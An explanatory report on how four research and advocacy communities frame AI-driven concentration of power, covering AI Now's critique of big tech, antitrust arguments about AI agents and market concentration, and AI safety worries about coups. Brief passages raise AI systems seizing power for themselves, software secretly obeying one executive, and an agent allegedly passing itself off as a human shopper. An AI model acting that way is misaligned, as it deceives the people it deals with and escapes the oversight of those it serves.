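# How AI ethics, antitrust, democracy and AI safety groups describe the concentration of power through AI

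## Four communities and what each means by concentrated power

AI concentrates power when the way people build, own and use it puts control over money, information, armed force or public decisions into fewer hands. Four communities of researchers and campaigners warn about this in similar terms, but their worries are very different. AI ethics researchers write about the dominance of large technology companies. Competition scholars write about market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Democracy-promotion groups write about digital authoritarianism, which is governments' use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, write about coups and permanent rule by a few.

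Much of the concern begins with the cost of the technology. Developers need compute, the chips and data centers on which they train and run AI systems. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, needed more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic) and hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model in 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Few companies supply this compute. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. However, some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that others can run and change the models.

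Suppose, then, that a single company holds the best AI model in the world and sells it to the national government.

An AI ethics researcher would ask who had a say in the purchase, and would expect the harm to fall first on the people officials use the model to sort, such as benefit claimants and migrants. The researcher would also see a private company gaining influence over public decisions without answering to the public.

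A competition lawyer would ask whether the government could switch to another supplier and whether the company can use the contract to keep rivals out. The lawyer would see a problem if the company could double its price next year without losing the government as a customer, regardless of how officials use the model.

A democracy campaigner would focus on the buyer rather than the seller. The purchase might be tolerable where courts and newspapers are free, but elsewhere a ruling party could use the same software to track and silence its opponents.

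An AI safety researcher would ask whose instructions the model follows, and what happens once it is far more capable than it is now. If the civil service and the army come to depend on the model, a few executives, or a president with a few loyal technicians, might take over the state without the thousands of helpers earlier plotters needed.

### Frames

All four observers could be right about the contract, but they frame it differently. A frame is a way of describing a problem that picks out its cause, culprit, victims and remedy. The idea comes from the study of communication, where Entman (1993), in *Framing*, argued that to frame a situation is to make some aspects of it more noticeable, and so to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of the cold war. Reporters treated foreign civil wars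 as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

This report takes cause and remedy directly from Entman. It divides the definition of the problem and the moral judgment into culprit and victims, because people who agree that power is too concentrated often disagree about who is to blame and who gets hurt. The following sections use these four parts to compare the cases.

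Frames can change decisions even when the facts don't change. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Among people told that the cautious program would save 200, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

What a frame leaves out also matters. Entman observes that in the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq, the news presented two options, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and hardly anyone in power felt pressure to discuss it. In the AI debate, a campaigner who has decided that the technology companies are to blame may similarly give little thought to what a government would do with the powers it took from them.

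### Where the communities come from

**AI ethics.** This community grew up around automated decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and parole, and the finding that such systems can repeat old discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its main conference, ACM FAccT (short for fairness, accountability and transparency), first met in February 2018 to bring together computer scientists, statisticians, social scientists and lawyers (ACM FAccT, 2018). The organizers now list the "distribution of power" among the questions they want papers to address.

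Part of this community does critical AI scholarship, which studies AI as a product of companies, labor and politics and examines whom it serves. Its best-known organization is the AI Now Institute, which began in 2017, became independent in mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors. The institute addresses lawmakers and regulators and works with a coalition of allied groups. Its report *Artificial Power* presents the community's case at length. For evidence, AI ethics researchers favor audits of systems already in use, documented harms and testimony from the people affected.

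**Competition scholarship.** American antitrust law dates from 1890, and for the past several decades courts have judged most cases by the effect on consumers, above all on prices. Neo-Brandeisians, named after the early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, want to change that standard. They treat private concentration as a threat to democracy as well as a cause of higher prices. Their leading organization, the Open Markets Institute, spent eight years as a program inside New America, a Washington think tank. *'Censored' by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade* (Morris, 2017) reported that New America let go of the program's head, Barry Lynn, in 2017, and that he launched the institute as a separate body.

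The movement soon reached the government. Lina Khan set out its tenets for European lawyers in *The New Brandeis Movement*, and in 2021 became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. More recently, according to Prospect, Khan co-chaired the transition team of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Competition scholars of every school try to persuade judges, enforcement agencies and legislators, so they use the kinds of evidence courts accept, such as market shares, prices, merger records and contract terms.

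Antitrust experts disagree about why concentration matters. Most care about it because it lets firms exercise market power. Neo-Brandeisians, according to an article for the American Bar Association, regard market power as a by-product of concentration that needs no separate analysis, and they also want to protect small suppliers and workers and to prevent oligarchy. Project Syndicate's *Biden's Antitrust Revolutionaries*, published as Khan took office, described the dispute as one between traditional technocrats and a rising movement. A competition lawyer who sees no abuse in the government contract, because the model is cheap and good, therefore still belongs to the antitrust community.

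**Democracy promotion.** These organizations come out of the struggles against fascism and communism. Freedom House started in New York in 1941 and publishes yearly ratings of political rights and civil liberties around the world. The US Congress has funded the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports activists and independent media abroad, since the 1980s. Such groups speak mainly to the legislatures and foreign ministries of democratic governments, and to dissidents. For evidence, they typically use country reports and indexes. One widely used index comes from the Varieties of Democracy project, known as V-Dem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The AI Power Disparity Index* cites V-Dem as a model for measuring the power of AI companies and other actors. Country indexes can show that a state has become less free, but they are poorly suited to detecting a company's power across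 borders, which may be one reason this community usually blames governments.

**AI safety.** This community has its own institutions, many of them outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, later warned that machines smarter than people might escape human control, and his writings drew many of today's researchers into the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the concern into academia, where most researchers dismissed it for years. Much of the community's money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. According to Transformer, one of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient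 Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

Members of the AI safety community first tried to persuade one another and the staff of the frontier labs, and more recently governments. They accept kinds of evidence that the other three communities would find odd. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* studies how the community produces knowledge and identifies forecasting and prize competitions as central practices, alongside web forums, career advice and technical papers. One reason for the informality is that a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years won't wait for a journal to publish. Another is that nobody can audit a catastrophe that has not happened, so the case for preventing one has to rest on experiments with present systems, historical parallels and argument. Critics reply that a small circle of friends and colleagues, funded by a few donors, can easily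 mistake its own consensus for a finding.

Concern about people using AI to seize power is a recent and small part of AI safety. The traditional fear is that an AI system will take power for itself. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and many still held this view, though more disputed the standard picture than McLean had expected. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people at a handful of organizations work on AI-enabled concentration of power. One of these organizations is Forethought, a research group whose report on AI-enabled coups is the best-known statement of the danger.

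### Overlaps and divisions

People move between these communities. In November 2021 Khan brought three AI Now researchers, Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, into the FTC as advisers on AI. They evidently saw AI ethics and antitrust as parts of the same job. Relations between AI ethics and AI safety have been worse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who recount the exchange, still call the two sides "overlapping communities."

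Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seem to take up each other's topics more readily than they write papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers from the same field. But when they classified researchers by the keywords in their papers, about half of those with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

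Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that the language of AI ethics and AI safety is becoming more similar, mostly because the language of AI safety has changed. They warn that some of the convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. The two fields still often approach the same topic differently. For example, AI ethics papers discuss open-weight models in terms of liability and accountability, while AI safety papers cover what a malicious user could do with them.

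Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map also suggests that concentrated power is a minority interest in both fields. They sort the risks in AI ethics papers under six broad headings, none of which is corporate power. Among AI safety risks, they list "AI-assisted coups" as one example under a heading for risks in particular domains, alongside the design of biochemical weapons. They took their broad headings from earlier surveys, so the choice of headings may partly explain the gap. No comparable count covers antitrust or democracy promotion.

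### Extreme power concentration

Writers on AI safety use "extreme power concentration" for the catastrophic version of the risk, in which a very small group gains lasting control over the decisions that matter and most people lose any say. In a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Hadshar applies the term only to human rulers and treats a takeover by AI systems as a separate problem. A small group that used AI to capture one government, even a strong one, would not qualify, because it would still face other states and institutions that it did not control.

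Hadshar distinguishes this outcome from existing inequality because today's powerful people and institutions still have rivals. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy produces at most a quarter of the world's output, and the largest company takes in less than 1% of it. A competition lawyer would consider the company figure irrelevant, because a firm with a tiny share of world output can still hold 83% of the market for AI chips.

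Stead and Hobbs try to define extreme concentration of power more exactly. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, including over the resistance of others, and they set three conditions for its concentration to be extreme. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power. Second, this must severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, which is also known as lock-in. They suggest that lock-in could happen if a ruler with loyal AI systems no longer needed generals and senior officials, or if automation left ordinary people with no labor to withhold.

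The three conditions contain no numbers, so two people could accept them all and still disagree about how small the group must be, or how long a regime must last before it counts as irreversible. They also seem easier to meet than Hadshar's standard. An alliance that permanently ruled most of humanity while one rival state held out would meet Stead and Hobbs's conditions but not Hadshar's standard, because it would not make all of the important decisions.

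By either standard, the company that sells its model to the government is far from extreme power concentration. It has better software than anyone else, which Stead and Hobbs list as one route to power, but it has not yet disempowered a majority or made its position permanent. An AI safety researcher will therefore treat the contract mainly as a possible first step toward such concentration, even though it already harms benefit claimants whom the model wrongly turns down and rival firms shut out of the market.

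## AI ethics: AI Now's "Artificial Power" report

AI ethics researchers start with the people on whom companies and officials already use AI, such as the benefit claimants in the government contract. Brennan, Kak and West (2025), three leaders of the AI Now Institute, gave the fullest statement of this view in *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025. They argue that a few technology companies are using AI to extend their existing power, and that employers and governments then use the companies' products on people who cannot refuse them.

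"Artificial Power" traces the concentration of power to a way of building AI that requires enormous amounts of data and compute. It blames the companies that control both and says that governments willingly help them. It identifies the victims as workers, tenants, patients, migrants and people on low incomes. AI Now wants to break up the companies, ban the most harmful uses of AI and organize workers.

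### Earlier versions of the argument

This focus on power predates ChatGPT. In *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, a one-page essay for *Nature*, Kalluri (2020) urged AI researchers to ask instead how a system shifts power. The words "good" and "fair" are so broad that almost any system can be called both. For example, a face-recognition system that makes equally few mistakes with every ethnic group may be fair in the usual technical sense and still help the police track protesters.

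Kalluri observed that most researchers try to give decision makers accurate information, and that few work for the people the data describe. Those people need ways to examine an AI system, challenge it and, if necessary, get rid of it.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that technology companies had gained control over much of AI research. She attributed the previous decade's progress mainly to data and compute that a few companies held, rather than to fundamental breakthroughs, and said that university researchers had to depend on those companies to take part. Whittaker, who had worked at Google, added that companies punish dissent and fund their weakest critics.

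This plays down the science, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a real technical advance. But most of its inventors worked at Google, which fits the point about dependence.

### How old advantages carry over to AI

Around 2012, developers found that they could greatly improve AI models just by applying more data and computing power to existing methods. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had plenty of both. Brennan and colleagues stress that pursuing scale was a choice, and that the companies with the most influence over research also had the most to gain from it.

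A new AI company has to rent computing power, usually from a company that sells rival products. OpenAI got Microsoft's cloud services at a fraction of the normal price. In return, it promised to spend billions of dollars on them and to give Microsoft a share of its revenue (20% in 2025). Anthropic made deals with Amazon and Google. Whenever someone asks a chatbot a question, the data center's owner earns money, even if the chatbot's developer makes a loss.

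The newcomer also has to reach customers. Google can offer its Gemini model to everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to its office software. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. When the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take such offers as evidence that even leading startups need a big company's access to users.

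In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's but had needed far less compute. Brennan and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their account. People use more AI when it is cheaper, they say, so cloud companies still gain, as do companies that can build AI into popular products. They point out that Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day on the news, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

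The contracts and the court ruling are documented. The conclusion that the same companies will win whatever happens is an interpretation, and one day of share prices does little to support it. It is also hard to test, because the argument is that scarce and plentiful compute both favor the big companies. The best counterexample would be a newcomer that reached the public without their help. OpenAI has come closest, since people went to ChatGPT directly, but ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's computers.

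### Whether open models spread power

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) respond to the objection that some developers give their models away. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they examine what openness changes at each layer of an AI system.

They start with the model itself. A developer may publish the trained parameters but restrict their use. Meta's license for its Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

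The next layer is data. Many developers who call their models open do not release the training data, so outsiders cannot check what is in it or repeat the training.

Models also depend on people who label data and rate answers, often for low pay. Companies disclose little about this work, and publishing a model does not give others the money to hire such a workforce.

The leading software frameworks for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are fully open, so anyone may use and change them. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, and both companies benefit because outside programmers learn to work with these tools and produce things that fit easily into the companies' systems.

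Even a team that got the model, data and software for free would still need compute, meaning the chips and data centers to train a successor or serve millions of users. Nvidia's proprietary programming software also makes it hard to switch to another company's chips.

Widder and colleagues acknowledge that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt them, but argue that this alone does not reduce the concentration of power. They note that large companies previously used many open-source software projects for their own benefit. *Open (for Business)* (2023), an earlier version of the article, found that "open" was often closer to marketing than to a technical description.

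The argument works well against the hope that published models will produce new rivals to the frontier labs, but it seems weaker from a user's point of view. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines still has to buy chips, but the model's developer cannot later raise the price or cut the hospital off.

### AGI, China and the quarrel with AI safety

Brennan and colleagues also argue that companies benefit from talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. If AGI is close, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centers, and AI's present harms look small. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for example, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. Such talk also turns engineers into authorities on nursing and teaching, while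 nurses and teachers become passive recipients of a great change.

Companies use the race with China in a similar way. Opponents of a federal data protection law and of a 2022 package of antitrust bills cited it to argue against new rules. More recently, companies have cited it to ask for help. OpenAI, for example, has argued that national security requires a copyright exception for training AI. Brennan and colleagues concede that the race can also hurt companies, since limits on chip exports closed a large market to Nvidia.

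This shows that the companies find such claims useful, but it does not show that the claims are false, because a company can also profit from a correct prediction.

Brennan and colleagues also direct this charge at AI safety. They write that the people who warn most loudly that AGI could destroy humanity have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because the warnings make its products sound all-powerful. They do not measure this effect.

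In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked governments to impose the pause if the labs did not act quickly. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper's title compares language models to parrots that string words together without understanding them.

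The four researchers disowned the letter within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter overlooked present harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted a story about AI that benefits the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

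Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cited, defended the letter, saying it is sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

The letter also addressed power more than its critics suggested, warning against leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders." However, it asked AI labs to write the new safety rules jointly with independent experts, which would have left the companies with a major role in the process.

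The critics claimed that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harm and flatters the companies. Researchers have since tested the distraction claim by experiment. Brennan and colleagues report evidence for and against the flattery claim. Concern about catastrophe led mostly to voluntary measures that companies helped to design, and it brought those companies closer to government. But companies evidently did not welcome the legal duties that might follow from such concern. In 2024, much of the industry fought a California bill that would have imposed modest safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it.

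### AI used on people

The best-documented part of *Artificial Power* concerns how employers and public agencies use AI. The report describes AI as mostly "used on us, not by us." Landlords, employers and government offices apply it to people who often don't know about it and have no way to opt out. Power here means the ability to make a decision about someone who cannot find out how it was made or get it changed.

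Michigan, for example, spent $47 million on a system to detect benefit fraud. The state accused more than 60,000 residents, and 70% of the system's determinations were wrong. US immigration officials repeatedly adjusted a tool that advised on detention so that it would never recommend release. Epic, which sells medical records software, advertised a model for predicting sepsis as 80% accurate. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before University of Michigan researchers measured its accuracy at 63%.

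Similar cases occur at private employers. Amazon can fire warehouse workers who spend 30 minutes "off task" on three separate days within a year, and helping a coworker with a heavy package counts as time off task. A 2024 Senate investigation linked the company's productivity quotas to unusually high injury rates.

Courts, official inquiries or academic studies have examined many of these cases, which makes them better evidence than most writing about AI and power. But Brennan and colleagues chose them because they went wrong. The cases show that such harm happens and how hard it is to undo, but not how common it is or that AI "consistently" makes people's lives worse.

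Most of the systems also predate ChatGPT, and many came from smaller vendors or from the agencies themselves. Brennan and colleagues still blame the largest technology companies because, they argue, the vendors depend on them. Sagitec, which sells software for government benefits, runs on Microsoft's cloud, and Palantir, which supplies immigration enforcement, runs on Amazon's. Brennan and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is like blaming an electricity company for what its customers do, and reply that cloud customers find it hard to leave and tend to adopt whatever AI their provider offers next.

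This explains how Microsoft could gain from a bad benefits system. That gain wouldn't make Microsoft responsible for the system's errors, and breaking up the company would not give claimants the right to appeal. The two problems, who owns AI and whom it harms, therefore need different remedies.

### What AI Now asks for

*Artificial Power* proposes some measures to protect people from decisions by AI and others to weaken AI companies. The first group would ban some uses of AI outright, including detecting emotions, denying health insurance claims and using surveillance data to set prices or wages. The report favors bans over audits because bans are easier to enforce and leave companies less room to evaluate their own work. The second group would bar cloud providers from the market for AI models and make companies delete models they trained on data they had no right to use.

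AI Now places its greatest hopes in organized workers. Nurses at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how sick patients were, and a union in Pennsylvania won a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI. AI Now also wants campaigners to take up local fights over data centers. According to the report, demand from data centers raised residents' electricity bills in Georgia by 37% in less than two years.

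*Confronting Tech Power*, the AI Now Institute's landscape report of April 2023, already contained much of this. Kak and West argued that the largest companies led in data, computing power and their standing as national assets against China, and they compared AI startups to barnacles on the hull of Big Tech. They had recently advised the FTC and thought the moment was "primed for action." Their main demand was that companies be required to prove their products harmless, rather than leave regulators and the public to find the harm afterwards.

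By 2025 the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and fired Democratic members of the FTC. Kak and West, now writing with Brennan, kept most of their demands for regulation but addressed them less to federal officials and more to unions, state legislators and local campaigns. They also paid more attention to the companies' control over access to customers, and to the possibility that AI was a financial bubble whose costs would fall on the public.

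The AI Now Institute's 2026 publications continue in this direction. In January it published *Reframing Impact*, on that year's AI summit. In April it published a toolkit for state and local officials who want to stop data center expansion, and the second part of *Uber for Nursing*, on apps that hire nurses by the shift. In October it co-hosted an event at which New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that the rapid spread of AI is not inevitable. The institute still engages with the federal government as well, and in June its staff testified before Senate and House committees.

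### Doubts about what AI can do

The weakest parts of *Artificial Power* are its judgments about the technology. The report said that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. It dismissed difficult mathematics benchmarks as tests of a narrow ability to answer closed questions. It cited scholars who hold that large models can only remix what people have already made, and it relied on a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

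By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had stumped specialists for decades, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people were using AI. It is no longer plausible that the companies are mainly selling a technology that doesn't work, though it remains unsettled whether investors have paid too much or whether scale alone will lead to AGI.

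The argument about power still largely holds, because it does not depend on how well AI works. *Artificial Power* says the companies' plans for AI would disenfranchise the public either way. An employer with a capable system has more power over its staff than one with a faulty system, because it needs them less. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reported that employment among younger workers was already falling in fields exposed to AI. Other causes may have contributed, but the figures fit AI Now's view that workers will not automatically share in the gains.

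Union bargaining becomes a weaker remedy as AI becomes more capable. Nurses can stop a hospital from using software because the hospital cannot run without them. If AI could do most of their work, a strike would cost the hospital much less, so unions may have only a limited time to bargain.

Brennan and colleagues insist that AI cannot run federal agencies, and they expect private companies to profit when it fails. They also say little about what would happen if AI could run them and a president no longer needed civil servants who might refuse an order.

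## Antitrust: the argument that a few companies will control AI models and agents

Antitrust enforcers can sue a company, block its mergers and change the terms on which it deals with rivals. Unlike a union's leverage, these powers don't depend on how many workers the company employs.

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, applies neo-Brandeisian thinking to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight instead of only answering questions. The institute blames the concentration of power on the large platform companies, which control the routes by which products reach people. It sees the victims first as users, merchants and rival developers, and then as citizens. Its main remedy is to make the companies open those routes to others.

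### From phones to agents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. Colville (2026) summarizes the institute's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. He thinks each company wants to run the single assistant a person uses to shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with government offices.

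The phone matters most here because the owner of its operating system decides which agents may carry out tasks such as rearranging a meeting, which may require reading an email, checking a calendar and sending a reply. Because most people carry only one phone, a rival developer has no other way to reach them, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out. App stores already work like this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says developers have to accept the terms of both Apple and Google because each company controls access to its own users. The results include high commissions and rules that stop developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay.

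Platform companies also own many of the services an agent would use. Besides Google's assistant, Colville lists 29 Google products, including Chrome, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and 18 Microsoft products. Some of these products steer users toward the company's own services, and some give the company's assistant data that an outside agent cannot get.

Shopping agents also need access to online shops. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent entered customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). The Open Markets Institute's *Amazon Seeks to Police Emerging AI Agent Market* (2026) points out that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, whose models power Amazon's own "Buy For Me" button, and has a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Amazon therefore has a reason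 to keep other agents out, but a shop may also have honest reasons for wanting to know whether a customer is a machine.

Finally, an independent agent developer usually has to rent both its model and its computing power from a competitor. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (Von Thun and Hanley, 2024), an earlier report for the institute, listed computing power, data, capital, technical expertise and existing families of products as sources of concentration. A company with all five can lose money on its agent for years, while a smaller rival runs out of cash.

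Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, also expected platform companies to control the first successful agents. They noted that people find it convenient to use a company they already know, and that platforms can buy or obstruct challengers. But they also saw agents as a major opportunity for challengers. A newcomer might replace Google and then behave much as Google did. The institute would then still be right that agents become a gateway, even though the "same gatekeepers" would not control it.

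### What a dominant agent company could do

Colville expects a company that dominated the market for AI agents to charge merchants high commissions, favor advertisers' products and use personal data to set each customer's price at the most they would pay. He also warns that the owner of a dominant AI assistant could influence what people learn about politics, since people already get news from assistants. In his view, the owner could also coerce people if they came to depend on its agents for essential services. For example, a company whose agent handled most of a country's shopping and benefit claims could threaten to withdraw it during a dispute with the government.

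These are forecasts about products that are only months old. The commercial part is more plausible, because search engines and app stores have already given their owners similar opportunities. The coercion argument depends on a much larger change, in which people stop using shops and public offices without an agent or can no longer do so.

Some of these harms can also occur without a monopoly. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents to serve the developers' own interests, and that no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts. Small companies could take hidden commissions too. Users could leave a small company more easily than a large one, but they would first have to find out about the commissions.

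### Brandeis, Bork and Khan

The institute's concern with politics goes back to Louis Brandeis. In *Other People's Money* (1914), Brandeis attacked a small group of New York bankers who sat on the boards of the railroads and manufacturers they lent to. Men from a handful of banks held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. A business that needed a large loan had to go to them, even if they had a stake in its competitor. Brandeis thought that people who depended on a few private men for their living could not act as free citizens. Some of his modern followers go further and argue that monopoly helps dictators come to power.

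Neo-Brandeisians see a similar dependence in the deals between AI developers and cloud companies.

American courts instead adopted the consumer-welfare standard, under which a judge asks whether a company's conduct raises prices, reduces output or makes products worse. The legal scholar Robert Bork had argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust law should serve only consumer welfare. The paradox, in his view, was that enforcers often made consumers pay more by protecting inefficient businesses. Defenders of the standard say that it gives judges something to measure, and that a judge who could punish a company simply for being large and influential would have few limits.

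In 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student, answered Bork in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. Amazon had kept prices low for years while earning little profit, so it looked harmless under the standard. Khan described how Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30% while competing with Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, then bought Quidsi in 2010 and later withdrew some of the discounts. The Supreme Court's test for predatory pricing requires proof that a company sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses. Khan argued that this is nearly impossible to prove against a company that sells thousands of products and can recover its losses years later on other products.

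Khan also objected that Amazon ran a marketplace its competitors depended on, and could use their sales to see which products to copy. She proposed either stricter rules on pricing and mergers or the duties of a common carrier, such as a railroad, which has to serve everyone on equal terms.

If a company gave away an AI agent at a loss for five years, a court concerned mainly with prices would see satisfied users, while Khan would ask which rivals would be left when the company started charging. But newcomers also sell at a loss. OpenAI lost money for years while it built a business that Google had to take seriously, and a strict rule against selling at a loss might have protected Google from that competition.

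People can worry about AI markets without accepting the neo-Brandeisian theory. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI both lowers the wages of displaced workers and raises the price of AI. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Trump, worries that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI products through prices or access to compute.

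### Why large models favor a few producers

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explained why only a few companies might survive at the frontier. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. They cost a great deal to train but comparatively little to run for each additional use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a question costs one cent. A company that answers 100 billion questions spends two cents on each, because training adds only one cent. A company that answers 10 billion spends 11 cents on each. The larger company can make a profit charging five cents, while the smaller one would lose money at that price. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one producer can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

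Vipra and Korinek also described other advantages of size. A company with many users learns from their questions and corrections, which helps it improve the model and attract more users. Chips, data and skilled engineers are scarce. A model can also serve many industries, so its developer can spread the cost of training across them.

They were especially concerned about vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production. The owner of the best model could enter legal research or customer service and give its own product better access to the model, which could turn one monopoly into several.

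Vipra and Korinek predicted a natural monopoly only for the most capable models and expected intense competition among less capable ones. They wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers. They also wanted regulators to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, because customers could not easily punish a monopolist by leaving.

The argument depends heavily on how much it costs to run a model. If running the model in the example cost 50 cents per answer, the large company would spend a total of 51 cents per answer and the small one 60, and the small one might survive by offering something better. Agents use far more computing power per task than early chatbots did, which makes AI less like ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing. Developers also have to train new models every few months to stay at the frontier. The expense keeps out companies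 with little money, but each new round of training gives well-funded competitors another chance to overtake the leader.

A financial crash could remove some of those rivals. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the AI boom to the railroad boom and warns that dominant companies could absorb weaker ones unless regulators act first.

### Measuring concentration

Enforcers often summarize a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give

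40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest merge, their combined share is 30%, and the index becomes

40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400.

A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which the Trump administration's enforcers kept in February 2025, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Enforcers presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves a market above that level and adds more than 100 points. This merger adds 400. It would also have exceeded the looser limits of the 2010 guidelines, which were 2,500 and 200 points. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the two small companies together could challenge the leader in a way neither could alone.

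*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. The three companies would contribute at least 2,352 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index even if their shares were equal, which gives the lowest possible total. The market is therefore highly concentrated under the American guidelines.

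The result still depends on what counts as the market. If people treat chatbots and search engines as substitutes, OpenAI's market share looks much smaller and Google's much larger.

The index is also of little use for judging deals between companies that don't compete directly. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share open-weight models, for about $13 billion. Nvidia mostly sells chips and Hugging Face does not, so the purchase would barely change the index in either market. But Bologa reports that the Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia could use the site to tie developers to its chips.

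Market shares also don't show who controls a particular system. If the company with 10% in the example supplied the software an army uses to choose targets and move troops, it would still add less to the index than any of the other three. The total would be 3,000 whether the army ran the software on its own machines or the company could switch it off remotely, and whether the software followed the chain of command or secretly obeyed one executive.

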